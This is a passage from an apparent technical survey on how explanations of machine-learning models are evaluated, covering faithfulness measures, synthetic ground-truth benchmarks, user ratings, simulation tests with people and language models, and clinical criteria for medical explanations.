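The leading explainers also gave different accounts of what the models were doing. For one model that sorted scanned documents into types, up to 80% of the features that an attention-based explainer ranked as most important came from the page image, while those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest came mainly from the text. Both explainers were among the top four for faithfulness. Explainers can therefore rank high on several measures that agree and still describe the same model very differently.

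Agreement may also be lower elsewhere. In M4, an earlier benchmark, common faithfulness measures often correlated only weakly with one another and could rank explainers in contradictory ways.

### Tests with a known right answer

Disagreements between measures would be easier to settle if researchers knew the correct explanation. Many older benchmarks tried to provide one by generating data from a formula and treating the formula's weights as the correct explanation. But a model trained on this data may not have learned the formula, and an explanation should describe what the model does.

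Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take the answer from the model instead. They started from FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds built from parts such as beaks, wings and tails, and turned the birds into black silhouettes. To get the true importance of a part, they remove it and record the change in the model's output:

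true importance of a part = f(x) − f(x without the part)

The training images include birds with parts missing, so removing a bird's wings does not create the kind of unnatural input that is a problem in most removal tests. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also turned each bird's outline into a time series by recording its distance from the centre at each point. For tabular data, they trained a network on three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and defined a feature's true importance as the change in output when its value goes down by one step.

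They then compared nine explainers with these answers. The table shows the average similarity scores, where 1 is a perfect match, for the explainers they tested on at least two kinds of data.

| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | | 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
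| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | |

No explainer did well throughout. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that different explainers suit different kinds of data, but some of the differences come from how they defined the right answer. A step of 0.01 is so small that the resulting change is almost the gradient itself, so the gradient's score of 0.98 is close to guaranteed. Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP explained something different, the change from a baseline of zero. In the hospital model, the same approach would treat the deletion scores as right and the Shapley values as wrong, although only the Shapley values add up to the total.

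Even with a fixed answer, the ranking depends on the measure used to compare explanations with it. For silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity score. But on a second measure, which tests whether important pixels score higher than randomly chosen ones, LIME came first with 0.93, while the gradient scored 0.50, no better than chance. Because a preliminary step separated the bird from the background, LIME rarely marked empty background as important, but it still failed to give each part of the bird the right importance.

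This framework tests explainers, but researchers can also use a known answer to test a measure, by checking whether the measure's ranking of explainers matches the ranking based on that answer. Such checks and other tests of measures have had discouraging results. Shanklin and colleagues cite an earlier study by Miró-Nicolau and two colleagues, which found that some fidelity measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

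Miró-Nicolau and colleagues didn't test whether their results carry over to ordinary models. They say that synthetic data may not capture the complexity of real data, and that such benchmarks should complement evaluations in real applications. The results may not carry over because removal tests are less reliable on ordinary models, which have seldom seen inputs with parts missing. The rankings also changed between the three kinds of synthetic data. In Saifullah and colleagues' tests on real documents, simple gradient methods were among the worst explainers on most measures, whereas the gradient was by far the best on the synthetic table. Those tests used other measures and models, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that doing well on a synthetic benchmark is weak evidence that an explainer will do well on a hospital's model.

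### Counterfactual examples and users' ratings

People's ratings are another possible yardstick. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared them with seven automatic measures of counterfactual examples:

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | the number of features changed |
| Proximity | the total size of the changes |
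| Closeness | the average distance from the altered case to its five nearest training cases |
| Diversity | how independent the changed features are of one another |
| Oracle score | the model's probability for the new label, multiplied by a second model's |
| Trust score | how much closer the altered case is to training cases with its new label than to those with any other |
| Completeness | the changed features' share of the importance of the five most important features, according to SHAP |

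Here, diversity concerns the features changed in one example rather than differences between several examples, and completeness can improve when an example changes more features than necessary. For the hospital patient with all three findings, removing the fever is enough to lose the "high" label. This gives a completeness of 0.35/0.80, or 44%, using the Shapley values for a baseline with no findings. Removing low oxygen as well raises completeness to 88%, but worsens sparsity from one changed feature to two.

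Liedeker and colleagues generated examples for models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is, and whether a patient has heart disease. They chose 85 examples that varied widely on the seven measures and recruited 167 people online to judge 12 examples each. Participants said whether the model's prediction seemed accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each example received about 24 sets of ratings, which the researchers also averaged into one overall score.

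Across all 85 examples, only the trust score had a significant correlation with the overall score, of 0.31. The correlations for the other six measures were below 0.1 in size. Results for the separate datasets differed sharply:

- For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity had negative correlations with several ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64.
- For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness had positive correlations with several ratings, from 0.37 to 0.52.
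- For heart disease, no measure had a significant correlation with any rating.

Liedeker and colleagues interpreted the mushroom results as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, and the obesity results as a preference for fuller explanations. These interpretations may be reversed, because lower numbers on their scale were better ratings (1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no"), and they don't mention reversing the numbers before computing the correlations. Either way, the correlation for diversity was positive for one dataset and negative for the other, so a developer couldn't use diversity as a general substitute for users' opinions.

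Combining the measures didn't help much to predict the human ratings. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven measures with five kinds of predictive model. On average, every kind of model predicted the ratings worse than guessing the mean rating. In the example they report in detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination used three measures and explained 33% of the variation. That figure is probably too high, since it is the best of 127 attempts on only 25 examples.

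The study is strong evidence against a close match between these measures and ratings, but it can't rule out a modest one. With 25 or 30 examples per dataset, it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It also computed 126 correlations within the datasets, of which about six would be significant by chance. Individual raters agreed poorly with one another, and even the averaged ratings were only modestly reliable, which lowers the correlation any measure could reach. A single method generated all the examples.

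The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. People's answers to the five questions were correlated, so they may have reflected a general impression more than five separate qualities. Similarly, participants in a study by Kulesza and colleagues gave soundness and completeness nearly the same ratings. People can also prefer the less useful system. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which participants rated one decision aid as more helpful and trustworthy but performed better with another. Low agreement with ratings is therefore a serious problem for a measure meant to predict what users will like, but not necessarily for a measure of faithfulness.

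Schuff and colleagues give another reason to score plausibility and faithfulness separately. If someone replaces a model with one that works differently but keeps the old explanation, the explanation is just as plausible but no longer faithful.

### Scores that lose their meaning as targets

A measure that works at first can stop working once developers compete on it, an instance of Goodhart's law. Schuff and colleagues studied this in HotpotQA, a public competition for systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles. Each system also has to pick out the sentences that support its answer, which serve as its explanation. The competition scores explanations by their overlap with sentences that human annotators chose.

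Schuff and colleagues had people recruited online rate the outputs of ten real systems and five artificial ones, which were added as extreme cases. One artificial system gave correct answers with random supporting sentences, and another gave correct answers but cited every sentence in all ten articles supplied. The automatic scores correlated poorly with people's ratings and became less informative the more the competition relied on them. Schuff and colleagues call this initial evidence.

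The competition adds to the problem by ranking systems on a joint score, which is based on multiplying answer precision by explanation precision and answer recall by explanation recall. A system with a precision of 0.8 for answers and 0.5 for explanations has a joint precision of 0.4. Raising its answer precision to 1 increases its joint precision to 0.5, although its explanations are no better.

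The wrapper that inflated comprehensiveness scores was a deliberate trick, but ordinary competition can also select systems that fit the quirks of a score. This risk has grown since Schuff and colleagues' 2022 study because researchers now build measures into training, as they did with SAEExplainer.

### Language models as judges

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the participants with language models. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 people with 38 runs each of GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. Each judge received the measurements of an iris flower, the average measurements of two species, and either a LIME explanation, a set of similar flowers with their predicted species, or no explanation. The judge then named the species and rated the explanation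 from 1 to 5 for understandability, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trustworthiness.

People, GPT-4o and Mistral all rated having no explanation differently from having one. But people's ratings of LIME and of similar flowers did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, while GPT-4o's differed significantly on all five and Mistral's on four.

Which model resembled people depended on the explanation:

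| Explanation | GPT-4o's ratings differed from people's on | Mistral's ratings differed from people's on |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | none of the five qualities | four of the five |
| Similar flowers | four of the five | none of the five |

GPT-4o's ratings differed from people's on all five qualities when there was no explanation to rate. Testing only LIME would have suggested that GPT-4o was a good substitute for people and Mistral a poor one, while testing only similar flowers would have suggested the opposite.

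These comparisons use average ratings, so they don't show whether a model and a person agreed about the same flower. Finding no significant difference among 38 judges doesn't prove that they agree, either. Running one model 38 times is also not like asking 38 people, because repeating nearly identical ratings makes them look precise without making them more representative. The statistic that compares differences between explanations with the variation among judges was between 22 and 29 for people but above 5,000 for GPT-4o, which suggests that GPT-4o gave almost the same ratings every time.

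In the species test, people's accuracy varied with the explanation they received, but GPT-4o's did not vary significantly. GPT-4o could presumably compare the flower's measurements with the species averages without the explanation, in which case its accuracy doesn't measure the explanation's quality. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can help with ratings but can't yet replace human judges.

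*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 newer models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, on versions of five published experiments. The models mostly did the participants' task with each kind of explanation, instead of only rating the explanations. The study also required less agreement with people, since a model had to put the explanations in the same order as people did but didn't have to reproduce their scores.

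A language model can make large errors in scoring two explanations and still rank them as people do, if the errors are similar. Suppose people rate explanation A at 3.5 and explanation B at 3.0. A model that overrates A by 0.8 and B by 0.6 scores them 4.3 and 3.6, which keeps the order. A model that rates A correctly but overrates B by 0.8 scores them 3.5 and 3.8, which reverses it. Kenny and colleagues show that the order is preserved whenever the difference between the two errors is smaller than the gap between people's scores. Language models are therefore most useful for comparing explanations of very different quality and least useful for choosing between two good ones, which researchers often want to do.

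In one of the original experiments, 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model's training data. Those who saw explanations of both the data and the model achieved the most, followed by those who saw only data explanations and then those who saw only model explanations. Kenny and colleagues gave each language model five attempts at the task and repeated this for 100 splits of the data. The rankings of 12 of the 14 models correlated positively with the human ranking, but the uncertainty range was entirely above zero for only five. A random ordering of three explanations has a positive correlation half the time, so a positive result for a single model is weak evidence that it agrees with the human ranking.

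Another experiment had asked people how likely they were to watch a recommended film, given different explanations of the recommendation. Across six kinds of explanation, GPT-5's average ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's. This is much better, though a model may have been trained on published results like these. In an experiment on estimating blood alcohol, the models had probably learned the formula already, so Kenny and colleagues replaced the data with invented data whose features were unnamed.

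They found that agreement with people tended to be positive for all the models and was generally highest for those from OpenAI and Qwen. They recommend using language models alongside user tests, not in place of them. Researchers could sensibly use the models to discard clearly worse explanations before recruiting participants, as Zhou and colleagues had proposed doing with formulas.

### What to report with a score

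Shanklin and colleagues recommend that researchers report a measure's comparisons, assessment and aggregation, and give a reason for each choice. A short evaluation card attached to each measure could list this information. The card would also need to include the replacement values, the direction of the scale, and the model and instructions used for any automatic judge.

Such a card would prevent some of the confusion described above. Readers of *DocXEval* would see that "infidelity" meant the version with added noise, and readers of Liedeker and colleagues would know whether a high number was a good rating. A synthetic benchmark's card would state that the right answer was the effect of one tiny step, which would help readers interpret the gradient's near-perfect score. If the card also recorded whether developers had used the measure to train or tune the explainer, readers could discount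 the result accordingly.

A card could include the evidence that a measure predicts something people need, although the card can't make the measure valid. For the seven measures of counterfactual examples, that evidence would be weak correlations with human ratings, at least one of which changes sign between datasets.

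## Testing understanding by asking people to predict the model

Someone who has learned from an explanation how a model works should be able to predict what the model will do in other cases. Simulation tests check this by comparing how accurately participants predict a model's outputs with and without explanations. The same test can compare explanations given as rules, feature scores, examples or prose, because it measures what people can do after reading them.

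### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed versions of both tests that later studies copied. Their forward simulation test has four steps:

1. Participants study 16 cases with the true labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They put these cases away and predict the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new ones.
3. They study the original 16 cases again, now with explanations.
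4. They predict the outputs for the new cases a second time.

The benefit of the explanations is

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

In counterfactual simulation, participants see a case, its true label, the model's output and an altered version of the case. They predict the output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The output stays the same for half of the altered cases, so someone who always repeats the original output scores only 50%.

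Feature scores do well on this test if they correctly predict the effect of single changes. For the hospital patient with all three findings, someone who subtracts fever's Shapley value of 0.35 from the risk of 0.90 would wrongly predict that the patient stays "high" without the fever, while someone who subtracts the deletion score of 0.50 would get the right answer. The same happens with low oxygen, so across the three single removals, the Shapley values lead to one correct prediction and the deletion scores lead to three.

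### Stopping participants from guessing the true label

People can predict an accurate model's outputs without knowing anything about the model. If the hospital model were right about 90% of patients, a doctor who diagnosed every patient correctly and ignored the model would predict 90% of its labels. Hase and Bansal prevent this by using equal numbers of the model's errors and correct outputs for each label, so the doctor would score 50%.

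They add three other controls:

- The test cases differ from the explained cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim had originally proposed showing people the explanation of the output they were to predict, but this can give away the answer. A LIME explanation, for example, includes an estimate of the output.
- Participants first make predictions after seeing the same cases without explanations, which provides a baseline.
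- Participants must answer every question. If they could skip some, very narrow explanations would look better than they are, because people would answer only where an explanation clearly applied.

*Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas, 2023) shows why the model's errors matter. In its forward simulation test, 241 people at a university predicted the outputs of a model that flags Amazon reviews that aren't about the product, in this case chocolate bars. The reviews were balanced between the two labels but not between the model's correct and incorrect outputs. Before seeing any explanations, the three groups of participants already correctly predicted 70% to 76% of the outputs. Explanations changed this by between −3.4 and +0.4 percentage points.

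The researchers suspect that many participants judged the reviews for themselves, since anyone can tell whether a review is about chocolate. The explanations may have been useless, or people may have been able to pass the test without them. Participants' opinions were also a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. On average, they ranked explanations based on frequent product words as the most useful, but the group that studied those explanations had the largest fall in accuracy.

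### A wrong belief that scores 95%

A participant can also do well with a false belief about the model if the belief fits most of the test cases. Suppose that 45% of the hospital's patients have both fever and low oxygen, 45% have neither, 5% have only fever, and 5% have only low oxygen. A participant believes that the model predicts "high" when a patient has a fever.

| Findings | Share of patients | Model's label | Participant's prediction |
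|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and low oxygen | 45% | high | high |
| Neither | 45% | not high | not high |
| Low oxygen only | 5% | not high | not high |
| Fever only | 5% | not high | **high** |

The participant scores 95% on randomly drawn patients, but only 50% on patients with just one of the two signs. Showing equal numbers of "high" and "not high" patients would still give a score of about 95%. Balancing the model's correct and incorrect outputs would expose the mistake only if the model's errors were common among patients with fever alone.

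Researchers therefore need test cases for which different beliefs about the model lead to different predictions. Patients with only one sign are such cases, since they also reveal who believes that low oxygen alone means "high". Counterfactual simulation can create such cases by changing the oxygen level to normal in a patient with both signs, but changing only the patient's age would not reveal the false belief. Accuracy on deliberately difficult cases doesn't show how often someone would be right on the ward. The 95% figure does, so a study should report both.

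The choice of cases also changes the size of the gain. An explanation that corrected the participant's belief would add 5 points on random patients and 50 points on patients with one sign. To make such results comparable, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

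Both gains then become 100%. However, the measure is unstable when there is little room for improvement. If the participant still made one mistake in 100 after the explanation, the normalised gain would be 98% for patients with one sign but only 80% for random patients.

### Small gains in experiments with people

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions of two models' outputs. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for census data. The table shows the gains in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points. The last two columns regroup the same predictions by type of test.

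| Explanation | Reviews | Census data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchors | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototypes | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Steps to a counterfactual example | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| All four combined | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance. Most estimates were uncertain by 8 to 12 points either way, so the study may have missed gains from the other explanations. Participants also studied the cases twice, and no group did so without explanations, so some of the gain in forward simulation could come from practice.

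A narrow explanation can give people no basis for predicting the model's output. In one such failure, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor for this output was the single word "bittersweet". The altered sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied. Across all the explanations, 7 of 13 predictions for the altered sentence were correct.

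Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, although they did not clearly improve participants' predictions. A one-point higher rating was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points. Hase and Bansal therefore found no evidence that ratings predict whether an explanation helps.

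*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) alternated two practice reviews with one test review, because some of Hase and Bansal's participants had found it hard to remember what they had studied. The study recruited 173 people online, about 25 per group, and used models that detect fake hotel reviews. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so guessing the true label does little to help them predict the models.

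Participants first guessed the model's output for a review, then edited the review to make the model less confident, without changing what it conveyed about the stay. They could see the effect of each edit immediately, and on average saw the model's response to 225 different texts. Explanations appeared only during practice, after each guess. Some explanations for BERT came from a linear model trained to imitate it.

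| Model | Explanation during practice | Outputs predicted | Outputs changed by editing, in test | Fall in confidence, in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 points |
| Linear | word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 points |
| BERT | none | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
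| BERT | surrogate's word weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| BERT | surrogate's word weights and 40 key words | 55.7% | **31.6%** | **23.6 points** |

No explanation significantly improved people's predictions, even for the linear model, whose word weights fully describe how it works. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations without being able to combine them into a prediction. Editing requires only the associations, and the differences between explanations were larger on this task. The surrogate's word weights, together with a list of key words, clearly helped people manipulate BERT. The benefit of the word weights was less certain for the linear model. Arora and colleagues call the extra fall in the model's confidence significant, but the reported uncertainty range just includes zero.

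### Predictions, preferences and real decisions

Explanations that help people predict a model may not help them make decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared these two tasks using photographs of meals. A simulated assistant judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

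In one experiment, 183 people predicted the assistant's answers. In the other, 102 people judged the meals, and 65 of them had the assistant's answers and explanations to help.

| | Predicting the assistant | Judging the meals |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | similar meals (62%) | ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation most people trusted more | similar meals (58%) | ingredients (65%) |
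| Accuracy when the assistant made a mistake, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the assistant made a mistake, ingredients | 41% | 48% |

Buçinca and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the explanations in the prediction task, either overall or when the assistant made a mistake. In real decisions, people were much better at overruling a wrong answer when they saw similar meals, but they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more. People in the prediction task happened to prefer the similar meals. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

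The researchers think attention explains the difference. People have to study the assistant's explanation to predict its answer, but they can ignore it when judging a meal. In a follow-up, 11 people judged the meals while thinking aloud, which made them pay attention to the explanations. Eight preferred explanations that used similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. This fits the attention theory, but the sample was tiny. The two main experiments also differed in that people saw the true fat content in the prediction task but had to estimate it in the decision task.

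Explanations improved people's decisions. Accuracy was 46% without the assistant, 68% with only its answers, and 74% with both answers and explanations. Even with explanations, people did no better than the assistant would have done alone.

### Language models in place of participants

Since these experiments, researchers have increasingly used language models as participants. They have also started testing self-explanations, in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer in prose.

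Mayne and colleagues tested self-explanations from 18 language models current in early 2026, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A panel of five models, some of them also among the 18, predicted how each tested model would answer a related question. The 7,000 question pairs came mostly from tables of real data on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features.

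Using real cases avoids impossible alterations, and keeping them similar avoids testing irrelevant knowledge. In an earlier study's example of the second problem, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, people need to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which its explanation doesn't mention.

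Reading a model's self-explanations improved predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The gain varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For instance, GPT-5.2 explained that it would let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, because it wouldn't actively intervene. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

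Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better for every family of models, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the unrelated models' explanations still produced about 90% of the gain, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on such knowledge.

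*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions. The table gives the range of gains across the three models, counting only exact matches.

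| Explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The most important sentence, named in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most important word or short phrase, named in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

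Fluent prose helped much less than naming the sentence in a stock phrase. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its value came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. In one case, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already stated that the passage didn't mention that office. A predictor could use that information without learning anything specific to Llama.

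### Language models that ignore the explanation

*ConSim* (2025), a framework for testing concept-based explanations, treats language models as a cheap approximation of human participants that can justify a later study with people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended *ConSim*'s experiments and found two ways for a predictor to score well without understanding the model.

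Predictors could do the model's task themselves. Given only a description of the task and the class names, they scored above 70% on several datasets. The model was wrong on half of the test cases, so always giving the true label would have scored 50%. To score 70%, a predictor must also match at least 40% of the model's errors. Balancing correct and incorrect outputs therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, because two models can make the same mistakes.

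Explanations then added little. For a model that identifies people's professions, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". The predictor scored 71.2% with either method's explanations. Gains were clearest on the difficult task of telling apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance. Instructing the predictor to imitate the model generally lowered its score.

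*ConSim* tries to prevent such guessing by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_1", but this creates another shortcut. In the hospital model, an explanation that only revealed that "Class_1" means "high" would let a predictor use its medical knowledge again. Poché and colleagues tested explanations that only revealed what the labels meant. These explanations beat every real method, although they contain no information about how the model decides. The researchers recommend including them as a baseline, using more of the model's errors, and choosing tasks that the predictor can't easily solve. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. Stronger models might use explanations better, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

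### Whether a machine's gain implies a person's

Hong and Roth's earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), gave the same kind of test to language models and people, using yes/no questions that require general knowledge. Self-explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker language model and 15 points for a stronger one. For 28 people who read GPT-4's explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

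The rules of the test may explain part of this contrast. People had to guess every time, but the language models could apparently decline to answer. For one type of question, the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of its gain may therefore have come from answering more questions. The language models' results also cover explanations by three models, while people saw only GPT-4's.

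Comparing individual answers avoids some of these difficulties. The language model made the same prediction as people about 60% of the time, both with and without explanations, while coin flips would agree 50% of the time. The results also depended on how the follow-up questions were written. People gained 6 points when the follow-up added background facts, but lost 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote it.

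There are also general reasons to doubt that language models can stand in for people in these tests. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that language models don't respond as people do to small rewordings that change the meaning. Counterfactual simulation relies on such changes. A language model can also apply every detail of a long explanation, while a person may forget it or stop reading.

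A machine's gain therefore shows that an explanation contains usable information, which is worth knowing before recruiting participants, but not that people will find or use it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use some human data to correct the simulated results statistically. Suppose language models gain 15 points on a large set of questions, and on a random sample of those questions they gain 16 points while people gain 3. The models overstate the human gain by 13 points on the sample, so subtracting 13 from 15 gives an estimated human gain of 2 points for the whole set. The estimate is valid under stated assumptions, but the method saves little human effort unless the models' answers closely track people's.

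### Prediction as a sign of understanding

Hase and Bansal argue that someone who can predict a model's behaviour understands why it produces its outputs. Mayne and colleagues similarly argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This is a good reason to prefer prediction tests to ratings, since a prediction is right or wrong whatever the participant thinks of the explanation. If people study an explanation and still can't correct their mistakes about the model, they haven't learned much from it.

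But people can predict a model's outputs without understanding it. Someone could memorise the labels of the eight kinds of hospital patient and score 100% without knowing how much fever adds to the risk. People can also understand something about a model without getting better at predicting it. In Arora and colleagues' study, the list of key words didn't help participants predict BERT's outputs, but it helped them change those outputs on purpose. Changing an output is as much a behavioural sign of understanding as predicting one, so it is an overstatement to call prediction the most direct sign.

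Most users also don't need to predict the model, because its output is already on the screen. A doctor needs to know when to distrust a "high" label. Buçinca and colleagues' prediction task did not detect a large difference in how well people caught errors. Predicting the model is closer to what a developer needs to anticipate failures on new kinds of input, or what a rejected loan applicant needs to work out which change would alter the decision.

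## Clinical and legal criteria for a good explanation

A doctor deciding whether to trust a "high" label needs different information from a loan applicant deciding what to do about a refusal. General measures don't account for this difference. In the hospital model, "age over 65 adds 0.10 to the risk" is short, stable and exactly true, but it is nearly useless on a ward because nobody can treat a patient's age, and age never changes the label. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a general weakness of formula-based measures, which involve no experts and so don't take clinical relevance or plausibility into account. But relying on experts is expensive, each specialty needs its own, and they may disagree. Several groups have therefore tried to write down what clinicians need, so that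 developers can check for it systematically.

### Five criteria for explaining medical images

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) sets out five criteria. They are based partly on a study in which 30 neurosurgeons tried a prototype that grades gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and commented on its heat maps.

| Criterion | What it requires | How to check it |
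|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Clinicians can read the explanation without technical knowledge | Show them sketches |
| Clinical relevance | The explanation fits the way clinicians reason | Discuss sketches or prototypes with them |
| Truthfulness | The explanation reflects how the model reached its output | Remove features in order of importance, or use artificial data with a known answer |
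| Informative plausibility | Clinicians can tell from its plausibility whether the output is right | Correlate plausibility with the quality of the outputs |
| Computational efficiency | Clinicians get it within a tolerable time | Record the time and computing power |

Developers use understandability and clinical relevance to choose a form of explanation, such as a heat map, and the other three criteria to choose a technique for producing it. Clinical relevance depends on how doctors read scans. They first find and identify abnormal features, then reason from those features to a diagnosis. A heat map can help them find a feature but does not describe what is abnormal about it.

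Truthfulness is another name for faithfulness. Informative plausibility differs from plausibility. Suppose the hospital model labels 80 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor judges whether the explanations from two explainers look plausible.

| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible explanations among the 80 right labels | 72 | 60 |
| Plausible explanations among the 20 wrong labels | 18 | 5 |
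| Plausible explanations overall | 90% | 65% |
| Labels that are right when the explanation is plausible | 80% | 92% |
| Labels that are right when the explanation is implausible | 80% | 57% |

Explainer A's explanations are more plausible, but they don't help the doctor decide which labels to check, since the label is right 80% of the time either way. Explainer B's explanations would help. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to choose an explainer for its plausibility. Explanations also needn't match an expert's annotation of the important regions, because an accurate explanation may reveal a fault in the model or a pattern that experts don't know.

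Jin and colleagues applied the criteria to 16 common heat-map methods on two tasks. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* (Hafeez, Memon and colleagues, 2025) describes these tasks as grading gliomas and identifying knee lesions. The scans combined several types of image of the same tissue, so a good heat map had to highlight the right place and give most weight to the right type of image. The methods passed on understandability, partly passed on clinical relevance and mostly passed on speed. All 16 failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility, and Jin and colleagues judged them unsuitable for clinical use.

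*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), a shorter paper by Jin and two colleagues, gives the reasons in the case of the glioma task. The methods' scores were low and unstable on artificial scans with a known answer, and the methods did poorly in a removal test. How plausible their heat maps looked also did not indicate whether the model's output was right.

An explainer that fails on truthfulness is clearly at fault, but one that fails on informative plausibility may not be. "High because of fever and low oxygen" is a truthful explanation of the hospital model's label, and a doctor would find it plausible for every patient who gets that label, including one who then recovered at home within a day. When a model uses sensible reasons and is still sometimes wrong, no truthful explanation of those reasons can expose its errors.

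### A checklist for clinical decision support

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, offer a broader list for systems that support clinical decisions. It has 14 items in four categories:

| Category | Items |
|---|---|
| Purpose | what the explanations are for |
| Clinical attributes | domain relevance, coherence, actionability |
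| Decision attributes | correctness, confidence, consistency, robustness, causal validity |
| Model attributes | narrative reasoning, bias and fairness, troubleshooting, interpretation, limitations |

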